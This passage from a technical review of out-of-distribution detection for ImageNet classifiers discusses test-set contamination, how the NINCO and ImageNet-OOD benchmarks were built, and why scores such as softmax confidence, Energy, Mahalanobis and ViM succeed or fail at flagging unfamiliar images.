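In 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues repeated the comparison with EVA02-L, a much stronger classifier, using the best of 21 detectors for each set. The cleaned samples gave a lower FPR@95 than the full sets in all 11 cases, and the average fell from 22.6% to 12.2%. Cleaning can also change which sets look hard. On the full sets, SSB-easy looked harder than ImageNet-O, with a rate of 30.0% compared with 18.0%. On the cleaned samples, that 12-point gap disappeared, and the rates were 7.3% for SSB-easy and 12.3% for ImageNet-O. The cleaned SSB-easy sample has only 151 images, so it may not really be the easier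 of the two.

### Can ImageNet-O still separate strong detectors?

The same formula suggests how low a score on ImageNet-O can reasonably go. Take c as 20.2%, from the audit. A perfect detector would reject every truly unknown image, so f is zero. FPR@95 uses the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary known images, so suppose that the detector also accepts 95% of the known objects in ImageNet-O. Then

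$$0.202 \times 0.95 + 0.798 \times 0 \approx 19.2\%$$

This is a new calculation based on the audit, and Bitterwolf and colleagues did not publish it. It means that even a perfect detector would appear to make errors on about 19% of ImageNet-O. Yet the best result in Rozumnyi and colleagues' tests, from EVA02-L with a variant of the Mahalanobis score, is 18.0%, which is apparently better than a perfect detector would do.

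Sampling error could explain a gap this small. The cleaned sample has 309 images, and a contamination rate of 20.2% then implies that the audit judged about 387 images and found known objects in about 78. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.202 \times 0.798}{387}} \approx 2.0 \text{ percentage points}$$

The 95% confidence interval for the contamination of the whole set is therefore about 16% to 24%, and the interval for the perfect detector's score is about 15% to 23%. These intervals account for chance in the choice of images, but not for mistakes by the judges or the unclear images they left out.

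The assumption about the 95% is a bigger problem. On the 309 cleaned images, the same EVA02-L detector had an FPR@95 of 12.3%, so it was far from perfect. Putting 12.3% for f and 18.0% for the reported rate into the formula gives

$$a = \frac{0.180 - 0.798 \times 0.123}{0.202} \approx 40\%$$

The detector seems to accept only about 40% of the known objects in ImageNet-O. This estimate is rough, because sampling error in the 12.3% alone allows a range of about 25% to 55%, but that whole range is far below 95%.

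AUROC suggests the same thing. If the known objects in ImageNet-O scored like ordinary known images, a perfect detector would score every truly unknown image below an ordinary known image, but would score the known objects lower only half the time. Its AUROC would be 0.798 + 0.202 × 0.5, or 89.9%. EVA02-L reached 95.8%, so its detector must give many of these known objects unusually low scores. That is plausible for an object that is in the background or atypical of its class.

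The effect of leaving known objects in the test set also depends on the score. In the ViT results for ImageNet-O, cleaning removed 91 images, of which about 78 showed known objects and the rest were unclear. The percentages before and after cleaning imply that the MSP had accepted 72 of the 91 and the Mahalanobis score only 51. A score can therefore have a lower error rate on the full set partly because it rejects more known objects.

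So a detector can score below 19%, but further progress below that point becomes hard to interpret. An FPR@95 of 18.0% means that EVA02-L's detector accepted 360 of the 2,000 images, and by the estimate above some 160 of these showed known objects. A new detector that accepted only 300 would be an improvement if the 60 additional images it rejected showed unknown objects, but its score on the full set would be 15% even if they all showed known ones.

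The full set can still show large differences between models. The best FPR@95 was 69.2% for a ResNet-50, 31.9% for a ViT and 22.7% for ConvNeXtV2-L, a large convolutional network. For detectors near the level of EVA02-L, the 309 cleaned images are a fairer test, but with so few images, an error rate of 12.3% has a 95% margin of error of nearly four points either way.

### Building NINCO

Cleaning an old test set removes images without replacing them, so Bitterwolf and colleagues also built a new one. They called it NINCO, for "No ImageNet Class Objects", and constructed it class by class:

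1. Choose a candidate class from an existing dataset, or download pictures for a new one.
2. Compare the class with the trained classes, using WordNet definitions, the biological classification on iNaturalist and Wikipedia. Reject it if it fits any of the names that ImageNet gives a trained class.
3. Look at every image and remove it if a known object is even partly visible.
4. Drop every ambiguous image, and every image in which the unknown object itself cannot be seen.

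The result has 5,879 images in 64 classes.

The second step often depended on details. ImageNet-1K has a class whose names include both "orangutan" and *Pongo pygmaeus*, the scientific name of the Bornean orangutan. A Sumatran orangutan belongs to a different species, but it is still an orangutan, so it can't count as unknown. A northern elephant seal can be used as an unknown object because the nearest class in the training set is "sea lion", and sea lions have external ears while elephant seals don't.

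In the fourth step, most of the images without a visible object were wildlife pictures that showed only tracks or remains. Bitterwolf and colleagues did all of this checking themselves instead of paying crowd workers, so that the same people researched each class and judged its images.

It is hard to keep 1,000 classes in mind, so the checkers saw the five training classes that a ViT ranked most likely beside each image. A known object that the ViT missed would not be on this list, and the checkers might miss it too. Any known objects left in NINCO may therefore be mainly ones that the ViT failed to recognise, and a better classifier could lose points for recognising them.

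Some NINCO classes very closely resemble a known class. For example, classifiers often confuse the Galápagos fur seal with the sea lion. To check whether the two can be told apart in photographs, Bitterwolf and colleagues used a ViT trained on ImageNet-21K, which has a fur seal class. It labelled 92% of the pictures "fur seal" and only 6% "sea lion". Errors on this class are therefore unlikely to be due to photographs that lack the information needed to distinguish the two animals.

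### Building ImageNet-OOD

Yang and colleagues wanted unknown images collected in the same way as the known ones, so they took all of theirs from ImageNet-21K. Because its labels overlap so much, most of their work went into removing classes:

1. Remove the 1,000 trained classes and all their ancestors and descendants in WordNet. This excludes "frozen dessert", for example, because ice cream is a trained class.
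2. Remove every class under "organism".
3. Remove every class that a broadened trained class would include, as "animal" includes the cat in the example of dogs and vehicles.
4. Compare the remaining classes with trained ones by eye, and drop those that people cannot tell apart in photographs.
5. Select 50 images at random from each class, and remove any that look mislabelled.

This produced 31,807 images in 637 classes.

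All organisms are removed because WordNet mixes biological groups with everyday ones and doesn't always connect them. For example, "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, but WordNet does not list it as an ancestor of the trained class that Yang and colleagues call "cattle". The first step would therefore leave "herbivore" in, along with an unknown number of similar cases.

The first two steps left 5,074 classes. Comparing each with all 1,000 trained classes would have meant checking more than five million pairs, so Yang and colleagues compared each trained class only with its sister classes, which share its direct parent. The sisters of "microwave", for example, include "coffee maker" and "oven". This left 13,831 pairs, and selecting the classes by hand took 20 hours.

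The shortcut of comparing only sister classes assumes that classes in different parts of the hierarchy rarely look alike. Yang and colleagues caught one exception, the aqualung and the scuba diver, but the shortcut could miss other such pairs.

The final check of ImageNet-OOD's images was also much quicker than NINCO's. It took six hours, which is less than a second per image if that was the total working time. If all 637 classes began with 50 images, the check removed only 43 of 31,850. ImageNet-OOD is therefore well protected against overlapping classes, but probably less so against known objects in the background.

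### What each set gives up

NINCO's weakness is that its images come from many sources. Of its 64 classes, 35 come from Species, only one comes from ImageNet-21K, and the rest come from Food-101 (photographs of dishes), MyNursingHome (indoor objects), Flickr and others. Yang and colleagues warn that such a mixture can introduce hidden covariate shift. A detector might then correctly reject an image because of its style rather than the object it shows, which would make NINCO too easy.

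ImageNet-OOD reduces this risk but contains no living things. New animals are among the most likely sources of confusion for a classifier with 120 dog breeds among its classes, and someone running a wildlife camera couldn't use this set to learn how the classifier handles them. NINCO fills much of this gap, with at least 37 classes of living things.

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested the same eight networks on both sets, again with the best detector for each case. Every network had a lower FPR@95 on NINCO, which is consistent with differences in style making its images easier to reject. But the two sets also contain different classes, so the comparison doesn't prove that style is the cause.

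| Network | NINCO | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.4% | 64.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 24.2% | 33.5% |
| DINOv3-7B | 18.1% | 38.4% |
| EVA02-L | 16.9% | 18.8% |

The choice of test set can change the comparison between two networks a lot. EVA02-L is only about one point better than DINOv3-7B on NINCO, but almost 20 points better on ImageNet-OOD. DINOv3-7B is a very large network that learned from unlabelled images before researchers fitted a final layer to ImageNet-1K. Averaging the two sets would hide this difference, so it is better to report the results separately.

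## Why a classifier can be confident about an object it has never seen

On NINCO, a carefully cleaned test set, the best detector for a ResNet-50 still accepted more than half of the unknown images. Softmax is partly responsible, because it discards information that could help a detector. The other cause is what a classifier has to learn in order to tell its own classes apart.

### What softmax leaves out

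Suppose a classifier with three classes gives one photograph logits of 8, 2 and 1, and another photograph logits of 6, 0 and −1. Every class is a worse match for the second photograph. But each of its logits is lower by exactly 2, so the top probability is the same:

$$\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8}+e^{2}+e^{1}}=\frac{e^{6}}{e^{6}+e^{0}+e^{-1}}\approx 0.997$$

No threshold on the MSP can separate these two photographs. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposes a simple alternative: skip softmax and use the largest logit as the score. This score, called Max-Logit, is 8 for the first photograph and 6 for the second.

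Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use all the logits. They define the energy of an image as

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{z_i}$$

Known images should have low energy, so the detector uses −E(x), which is 8.003 for the first photograph and 6.003 for the second. The MSP is related to both scores:

$$\log \text{MSP}(x)=\max_i z_i-\log\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{z_i}$$

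The two terms on the right are Max-Logit and the negative energy. Both tend to be higher for known images, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the difference between known and unknown images. Liu and colleagues report an example in which a CIFAR-10 photograph and an unknown picture of a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11. Across six sets of unknown images, using Energy instead of confidence lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's average FPR@95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose by only one percentage point, and it fell on two of the six sets.

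Softmax also gives low confidence to known images that resemble several classes. If a dog could belong to either of two similar breeds, its logits might be 8, 8 and 1. Its MSP is then 50%, compared with 99.7% for the photograph with logits of 6, 0 and −1. Max-Logit and Energy both rank the dog above that photograph. Hendrycks and colleagues expected this problem to grow with the number of similar classes. With a classifier for 365 kinds of scene, Max-Logit raised the average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%, but with the ten CIFAR-10 classes the gain was only 0.14 points. However, Max-Logit worsened the results of most of Galil and colleagues' ImageNet models, so a long class list doesn't guarantee an improvement.

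One possible reason is that training doesn't directly control the overall level of the logits. The training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding the same number to all of an image's logits leaves the loss unchanged. The two photographs above differ by the same amount in every logit, but real images may not. Using CLIP, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* that known and unknown images often had similar average logits, but the known images had a higher peak and the unknown images had flatter logits. Max-Logit uses only the top logit, so their score, LogitGap, averages the differences between the top logit and the others. LogitGap is 6.5 for both photographs because, like softmax, it doesn't change when every logit drops by the same amount. But it does distinguish a gap of 6 from a gap of 12,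 while softmax gives a probability close to 1 for both.

### Measuring distance in the internal representation

A different approach looks at the representation in the second-to-last layer, before the network turns it into logits. A one-dimensional example shows what this can add. Suppose that a single measurement separates two equally common classes. Its values cluster around −1 for the first class and +1 for the second, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The probability of the second class is then

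$$P(\text{second}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}}$$

The probability of the second class is 88% at its centre, x = 1, and more than 99.9999% at x = 10. The probability at x = 10 is correct as a comparison, because the second class is far more likely than the first to produce that value, but it doesn't show that both classes are extremely unlikely to produce it.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, therefore measure how far an image is from the nearest class. They average the representations h(x) of each class's training images to get a class mean $\mu_c$. They also compute one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which describes how much the representations vary around their means in each direction. The Mahalanobis score is

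$$M(x)=\max_c\left[-(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c)\right]$$

In the one-dimensional example, the score is 0 at x = 1 and −81 at x = 10, so a threshold can reject the second value. With more dimensions, the matrix makes a deviation count for less in directions where known images vary a lot. If the variance is 1 in one direction and 100 in another, a deviation of 3 in the first direction adds 9 to the squared distance, but a deviation of 10 in the second adds only 1. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as the unknown images, the basic score had an AUROC of 93.9%, compared with 89.9% for the MSP.

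The representation can also contain information that never reaches the logits. ResNet-50 describes an image with 2,048 numbers and converts them into 1,000 logits, so the representation can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any logit. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment that altered images drastically along such directions. The altered images looked nothing like the training images, but the classifier remained highly confident.

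ViM, short for Virtual-logit Matching, combines this information with the logits in four steps:

1. Find the directions in which the representations of training images vary most (1,000 of them for a network like ResNet-50).
2. For a new image, measure the length r(x) of the part of its representation that lies outside these directions, called the residual.
3. Multiply r(x) by a constant α, chosen so that over the training images its average equals the average largest logit.
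4. Add the result to the list as an extra logit and apply softmax.

The probability of the extra logit is the score, and a high value means that the image is probably unknown:

$$\text{ViM}(x)=\frac{e^{\alpha r(x)}}{e^{\alpha r(x)}+\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{z_i}}$$

The ViM score ranks images in the same order as αr(x) − log Σ exp(z_i), the scaled residual minus the negative energy. If the photograph with logits of 8, 2 and 1 has an extra logit of 7, and the one with logits of 6, 0 and −1 has an extra logit of 9, their ViM scores are 27% and 95%, although their MSPs are identical.

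Wang and colleagues compared these scores on BiT, a relative of ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1K:

| Score | Computed from | AUROC on ImageNet-O | AUROC on iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Probabilities | 57.1% | 87.9% |
| Max-Logit | Logits | 63.0% | 86.8% |
| Energy | Logits | 63.6% | 84.5% |
| Residual alone | Representation | 81.6% | 76.8% |
| Mahalanobis | Representation and class means | 80.4% | 85.7% |
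| ViM | Representation and logits | 83.9% | 89.3% |

The ImageNet-O column makes the MSP look weaker than it is, because Hendrycks and colleagues used the MSP to select those images. On the iNaturalist plants, which nobody selected by confidence, the MSP beats the Mahalanobis score. The residual does worst there. Its average length was 4.65 for the plants and 8.16 for Textures, so the plants lie much closer to the directions in which known images vary.

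### Uncertainty about which label, and about whether any label applies

Every score so far depends on a network that learned to tell known classes apart. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that such a network is the wrong starting point. Its probabilities express uncertainty about which known label applies, on the assumption that one of them does. A detector needs the probability that no known label applies. If a share π of all images are unknown, Bayes' rule gives this as

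$$P(\text{unknown}\mid x)=\frac{\pi\,p(x\mid\text{unknown})}{\pi\,p(x\mid\text{unknown})+(1-\pi)\,p(x\mid\text{known})}$$

The formula does not depend on which known label is most likely, so how easy an image is to label does not determine whether its object is known, or how certain that is.

Li and colleagues' main example is a cat-and-dog classifier given a picture of an airplane. Training rewards the network for finding features that differ between cats and dogs. Detecting fur doesn't help, since both animals have it, and detecting wings doesn't help, since neither does. Suppose the network has learned to treat pointed shapes near the top of the picture as evidence for "cat", because of the ears. An airplane's tail fin could then produce a high cat logit and a low dog logit, which softmax would convert into high confidence in "cat". A person would see that the picture shows neither animal,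 but the training task never required the network to make that judgement.

Li and colleagues reproduced this with a small network trained on cars and trucks. The network labelled many dogs "truck", with confidences that overlapped completely with those for real trucks. Classifiers with more classes can make such errors too. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) shows an unaltered photograph of a chimpanzee that a classifier for the ten CIFAR-10 classes labelled "dog" with 100% confidence.

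A classifier can also have low confidence on a known image, for instance when several labels fit it. A photograph of a desk with a monitor and a keyboard fits three ImageNet classes, so a classifier should divide its probability among them. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find the ImageNet images with several valid labels, then tested whether logit-based scores could separate them from ImageNet-OOD. The AUROC was only about 0.6. This comparison was deliberately hard. With all the known images included, the MSP averaged 79.8% on ImageNet-OOD in Yang and colleagues' tests. But a camera in a cluttered office might mostly take pictures with several valid labels.

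Li and colleagues then measured how many unknown images get high confidence, using 14 networks and three test sets (ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist). The MSP had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%. The averages for Max-Logit, Energy and entropy were also above 60%. Results varied a lot between networks, as these figures for FPR@95 show:

| Network | Score | ImageNet-OOD | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
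| ResNet-50 | MSP | 77.4% | 66.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Max-Logit | 80.4% | 54.4% |
| ViT-G/14 DINOv2 | MSP | 56.2% | 48.0% |
| ViT-G/14 DINOv2 | Max-Logit | 44.8% | 34.4% |

DINOv2 is a family of networks that learn from a very large collection of unlabelled images, and ViT-G/14 is its largest member.

Contamination accounts for some of these errors. Li and colleagues single out the "striped" pictures in Textures, on which every logit-based score did about as well as guessing. But many of those pictures show zebra stripes, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. Contamination can't explain why ResNet-50, using MSP, accepted 70.3% of the iNaturalist plants as known, because very few of those pictures contain known objects.

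### How much the representation contains

Scores based on the network's representation avoid softmax, but they can't separate objects that the network never learned to tell apart. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, with 95% accuracy, and showed it dogs. Training hadn't required the network to tell dogs from cats, and its representations of the two overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%.

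To measure this loss on ImageNet, Li and colleagues used what they call an oracle. They computed a trained network's representations of known and unknown images, trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups, and tested it on held-out images from both. The oracle has an advantage that no real detector has, because it learns from labelled examples of the unknown objects it will be tested on. If it still confuses a known image with an unknown one, the network probably represents them too similarly. Li and colleagues report the remaining error as 1 − AUROC, the share of known-unknown pairs that the oracle ranks in the wrong order.

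For ViT-G/14 DINOv2, the remaining error on ImageNet-OOD was over 5%. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, meaning that no score computed from the same representation could remove it, but this claim is a little too strong. The oracle can only draw a flat boundary, so a more flexible classifier might separate some of the remaining pairs. The Mahalanobis score, for example, has curved boundaries. Any known objects left in ImageNet-OOD would also increase the oracle's error. The limit applies to one network's representation, so another network's could be lower.

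If the remaining error is only slightly above 5%, the oracle orders nearly 95% of pairs correctly, so the representation contains most of the information that a detector needs. Real detectors fell well short of this, and much of the gap comes from not knowing which directions in the representation matter. When Li and colleagues used the unknown images to choose a smaller set of directions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions differed between test sets, and those chosen for ImageNet-OOD made the score perform worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

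*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) found a similar gap with scanned documents, text and other data. The study used measurements of how a network's representation changes when parts of the network are switched off, rather than the representation itself. Across 19 settings, a linear classifier that had seen labelled unknown examples reached an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such examples closed the gap. In the hardest case, messages from a newsgroup about Macintosh hardware, the AUROC was 0.88 with labelled examples and between 0.51 and 0.60 without them.

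A more accurate description of the known images doesn't necessarily help detect unknown ones either. Lee and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis score beat ordinary Euclidean distance on CIFAR-10 because it takes the covariance into account. Li and colleagues found the reverse with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. As they replaced the measured covariance step by step with one that treats all directions alike, the description of known images became less accurate, but detection of ImageNet-OOD images steadily improved.

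### Uncertainty about the network's parameters

Training the same network several times gives different weights each time, and the resulting networks may disagree about an unfamiliar image. This suggests another detector: train several networks, called an ensemble, and measure how much they disagree. Their total uncertainty, the entropy of their averaged probabilities, has two parts:

$$\underbrace{H\!\left(\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_{m}p_m\right)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_{m}H(p_m)}_{\text{average within networks}}+\underbrace{I}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

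Here $p_m$ is the list of probabilities from network m, M is the number of networks and H is entropy. Researchers call the disagreement term epistemic uncertainty, uncertainty that comes from limited knowledge of the right parameters. Suppose two networks classify an image as cat or dog. If one gives "cat" 99% and the other gives "dog" 99%, the total is 0.693, the average within networks is 0.056 and the disagreement is 0.637. If both give "cat" 99%, the disagreement is zero, even if the picture shows an airplane.

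More training data should reduce the uncertainty in a classifier's parameters, called epistemic uncertainty. Li and colleagues imagine a classifier trained on unlimited photographs of its known classes. It would have no epistemic uncertainty left, but objects outside those classes would still be unknown to it. The researchers tested this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, estimating the uncertainty in its last layer. As the training set grew, detection of unknown objects got worse and approached that of an ordinary classifier with fixed parameters.

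This experiment is less general than the argument because it treated only the last layer's weights as uncertain. A whole network can have many settings of its weights that give the same labels to every cat and dog but different labels to airplanes, and more pictures of cats and dogs wouldn't necessarily remove those differences. The more basic objection holds for any amount of data. Comparing the networks measures disagreement about the label, and they may all rely on the same misleading feature. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) makes the same distinction between where an image came from and what remains uncertain about its label.

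Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, note that disagreement among M networks cannot exceed log M, which is about 1.61 for five networks, so very different degrees of unfamiliarity can produce similar scores. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 and mixed pictures of house numbers into the test images. The house numbers tended to have high total uncertainty, but the networks did not disagree systematically more about them than about known images.

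Ensembles can still improve a detector. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared methods of estimating uncertainty with ResNet-50 on ImageNet. An ensemble and several other methods clearly beat a single network on Textures and iNaturalist. Averaging several networks can cancel errors that only one of them makes, but not errors they share.

### Confidence far from the training data

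*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that the most common network designs cause some overconfidence. The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero, and networks such as ResNet-50 apply it after most of their layers. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

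Take an input x and multiply all its values by a growing number α. The input moves outward in a straight line and eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the logit of class k is

$$z_k(\alpha x)=\alpha\,v_k^\top x+a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed for that region. Unless two classes have identical $v_k$, the gap between the top logit and the rest grows in proportion to α for almost every x, and the confidence approaches 100%. For example, if there are two classes and the gap is 0.2α, the confidence is 88% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 50.

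Max-Logit and Energy can fail in the same way, because the top logit itself may keep rising. The Mahalanobis score does not fail this way, because it measures how far the representation is from the nearest class mean. Logits are a linear function of the representation, so the gap between them can grow without limit only if that distance does too.

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum. The pictures in ImageNet-O also come from the same collection as the training images and have ordinary brightness and contrast, so they are not far from the training data in the theorem's sense. Many of them more plausibly receive high confidence because they share features with a known class, as a chimpanzee does with a dog. Hein and colleagues show that another design, the radial basis function network, gives all classes nearly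 equal probability far from the training data. That would fix the problem the theorem describes, but not high confidence caused by shared features.

### Is the whole approach misconceived?

Li and colleagues call the use of classifiers trained only on known classes "fundamentally flawed" for detecting unknown objects. Yet all the scores in Wang and colleagues' comparison beat chance, and they usually work better with better networks. On the everyday photographs of OpenImage-O, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) had an AUROC of 84.2% with BiT and 92.5% with a ViT pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. The same change of network raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC from 83.1% to 97.5%.

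Li and colleagues found the same trend in 54 networks. Up to about 75% accuracy on ImageNet, the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) rose almost linearly with accuracy. Above that, the results on ImageNet-OOD varied more, and pre-training made a larger difference. Part of the best networks' lead on ImageNet-OOD comes from pre-training on ImageNet-21K, which contains the test images.

These results show that confidence contains some information about unknown objects. That is compatible with Li and colleagues' claim that uncertainty about the label and uncertainty about whether any label applies are different quantities, because different quantities can still be correlated. The strength of the correlation depends on the unknown objects, so an operator can't rely on a good average for a particular new class, such as the viceroy butterflies that Galil and colleagues' models tended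 to classify as monarchs.

The objection is weaker where it relies on classifiers with two or three classes. A network with 1,000 classes has to learn many features, including wings if one of the classes is "airliner", and many unknown objects will lack the combination of features that marks any known class. The oracle's success with DINOv2 suggests that broad pre-training extends this further. The remaining errors mostly involve unknown objects that differ from a known class in some detail that didn't matter during training.

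Li and colleagues would prefer methods that estimate the probability that an image comes from a different distribution. By the formula above, this requires p(x | unknown), and photographs of known objects provide no information about it. Any detector that learns only from known images therefore has this problem, including generative models, which estimate p(x | known) directly. Adding examples of unknown objects to the training data provides information only about objects like those examples.

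Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which known images have values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unknown images have the same distribution shifted to a mean of 2. A detector that models the known images perfectly gives the highest scores to values near 0, and its AUROC is 85.5%. A detector that always scores lower values higher models the known images very badly but reaches 92.1%. Li and colleagues take this as evidence against relying on a model of the known images. But if the unknown images had a mean of −2 instead, the second detector's AUROC would fall to 7.9%, while the first's would still be 85.5%. The first detector is therefore the safer choice when we don't know on which side the unknown images will fall.

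## Testing whether a score responds to new objects or to changed appearance

A detector's AUROC on a set of unknown objects can reflect the style of the photographs as well as the objects. ImageNet-OOD helps to tell the two apart, because its photographs show new classes but come from the same collection as the training images. Yang and colleagues compared it with sets of known objects in changed styles, using nine scores. Five of them are the MSP, Max-Logit, Energy, the Mahalanobis score and ViM. The other four are:

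- ReAct, which caps unusually large values in the representation before computing Energy
- ASH-B, which keeps only the largest values in the representation and replaces each with their average
- KNN, which measures the distance to the nearest training images
- Max-Cosine, a form of Max-Logit that ignores the length of the representation

### New classes and new styles at the same distance

Images far from the training set are usually easier to detect, so a fair comparison needs new objects and new styles that are about equally far away. Yang and colleagues arranged this in four steps:

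1. Take ImageNet-OOD and ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys and other renditions of 200 trained classes.
2. Measure the distance from each image to the closest ImageNet-1K image, using a separate network that learned without labels from a different photo collection.
3. Divide each set into 100 groups of images at similar distances, which gives about 300 images per group.
4. Score the images with an ordinary ResNet-50, and compute the AUROC of each group against ImageNet-1K images.

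AUROC rose with distance, as expected. But at similar distances, Energy, ViM and ReAct were clearly better at separating renditions of known objects from ordinary photographs than at separating new objects from them. To test the difference, Yang and colleagues fitted a line to each set of 100 groups:

$$\text{AUROC} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{distance}$$

For Energy, the 95% confidence interval for α was 85.0–87.4% on ImageNet-R and 75.5–77.9% on ImageNet-OOD. ViM and ReAct also had separate intervals on the two datasets, but the MSP's intervals overlapped.

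Comparing α is a little crude because it gives the gap between the lines at a distance of zero, which is the gap at every distance only if the slopes are equal. The overlap for the MSP also doesn't prove that it responds equally to both shifts. More seriously, ResNet-50 mislabels many renditions, so some of the low scores could be useful warnings of a wrong label.

Another of their measurements answers that objection by counting only images that the classifier labelled correctly. Yang and colleagues set each score's threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD, then checked how many correct answers the detector would throw away:

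| Score | Ordinary ImageNet-1K images | Corrupted images (ImageNet-C) | Renditions (ImageNet-R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Max-Logit | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| ReAct | 27.1% | 73.5% | 68.0% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.0% | 91.7% | 80.2% |

On ordinary photographs, the MSP, Max-Logit and Energy reject about the same share of correct answers. On renditions, Energy rejects 61% of them and the MSP 42%. Both new-class detection and failure detection count these rejections as errors. The MSP does best of the six scores, but it still rejects more than half of the correct answers on corrupted images.

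### The zoomed ostrich

A simpler check is to change the appearance of one known image and see how far its score moves. Yang and colleagues used an ImageNet-1K photograph of an ostrich, which a ResNet-50 labelled correctly with almost 100% confidence. They then zoomed in on the bird. The label stayed the same and the confidence fell only to 98%, but some of the other scores fell much further. The table shows the share of ImageNet-OOD images that the ostrich outscored:

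| Score | Original photograph | After the zoom |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | more than 99% | 95.3% |
| Energy | more than 99% | 83.7% |
| ViM | more than 99% | 61.6% |
| ReAct | more than 99% | 61.4% |

At a threshold that rejects 75% of ImageNet-OOD, the MSP and Energy would accept the zoomed ostrich, but ViM and ReAct would reject it.

The MSP is steadier partly because softmax flattens out near 100%. In a two-class classifier, if the top logit leads by 10, the confidence is 99.995%. If the top logit drops by 6, Max-Logit also drops by 6, but the lead is still 4 and the confidence only falls to 98.2%. This flattening helps keep the MSP steady for the zoomed ostrich, but it can also hide a real difference between a known object and an unknown one.

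Yang and colleagues chose the ostrich to illustrate their point, so this single example doesn't show how often a zoom has this effect. Anyone with a classifier could estimate that by repeating the test on a few hundred correctly labelled photographs.

### Scores from untrained networks

A network with random weights has not learned any classes, so no image should be more familiar to it than another. Yang and colleagues argue that a good detector applied to such a network should have an AUROC of about 50% on any test set. They tested seven scores on five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. The known images were ordinary ImageNet-1K images, and the test sets were ImageNet-OOD, ImageNet-R and the most severe blurring and noise from ImageNet-C.

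On ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was close to 50%. But the detectors tended to treat blurred images as unknown (AUROC above 50%), and noisy images and the renditions in ImageNet-R as known (AUROC below 50%). The same problem occurred with two other convolutional designs, DenseNet-121 and Wide ResNet-50, although ViM passed the check on DenseNet-121. A likely reason is that even random filters respond to contrast and fine detail, which blurring removes and noise adds.

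The argument is weaker for the Mahalanobis score, KNN and ViM than for the MSP and Energy, because only the first three compare an image with stored information about the training images. Even when the weights are random, a blurred image may really be unusual by that comparison. The experiment also doesn't show how much of a trained network's response to blur has the same cause.

Anyone building a test set can check it with little computation by scoring the images with an untrained network. An AUROC near 50% suggests that the unknown images match the known ones in basic properties such as sharpness and contrast, as those in ImageNet-OOD seem to. If the AUROC is far from 50%, a detector could succeed on the set without recognising anything in the images.

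### Results over 13 networks

Yang and colleagues also tested all nine scores on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The table gives the average AUROC. The known images in the first two columns of results are ordinary ImageNet-1K photographs. The third column uses sketches of the trained classes as the known images and ImageNet-OOD photographs as the unknown images. The last column gives results for failure detection on the same images as the second.

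| Score | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | New classes, sketches against ImageNet-OOD | Failures, ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 46.4% | 86.9% |
| Max-Logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 41.0% | 84.1% |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 38.0% | 84.8% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 39.9% | 83.1% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 31.8% | 82.5% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 41.8% | 81.0% |
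| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | 36.9% | 65.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 30.7% | 65.9% |
| KNN | 76.0% | 59.3% | 26.3% | 55.0% |

On OpenImage-O, ViM beats the MSP by 4.3 percentage points and ASH-B beats it by 5.5. On ImageNet-OOD, ViM's advantage disappears and ASH-B does slightly worse than the MSP. The largest gains over the MSP there are 0.9 points for Max-Cosine and 0.7 for Max-Logit.

Yang and colleagues examined the images on which a newer score and the MSP disagreed most. ViM tended to reject pictures that looked like textures, and ASH-B those containing text. OpenImage-O seems to have more such pictures, so part of the newer scores' advantage on that set probably came from how the pictures looked.

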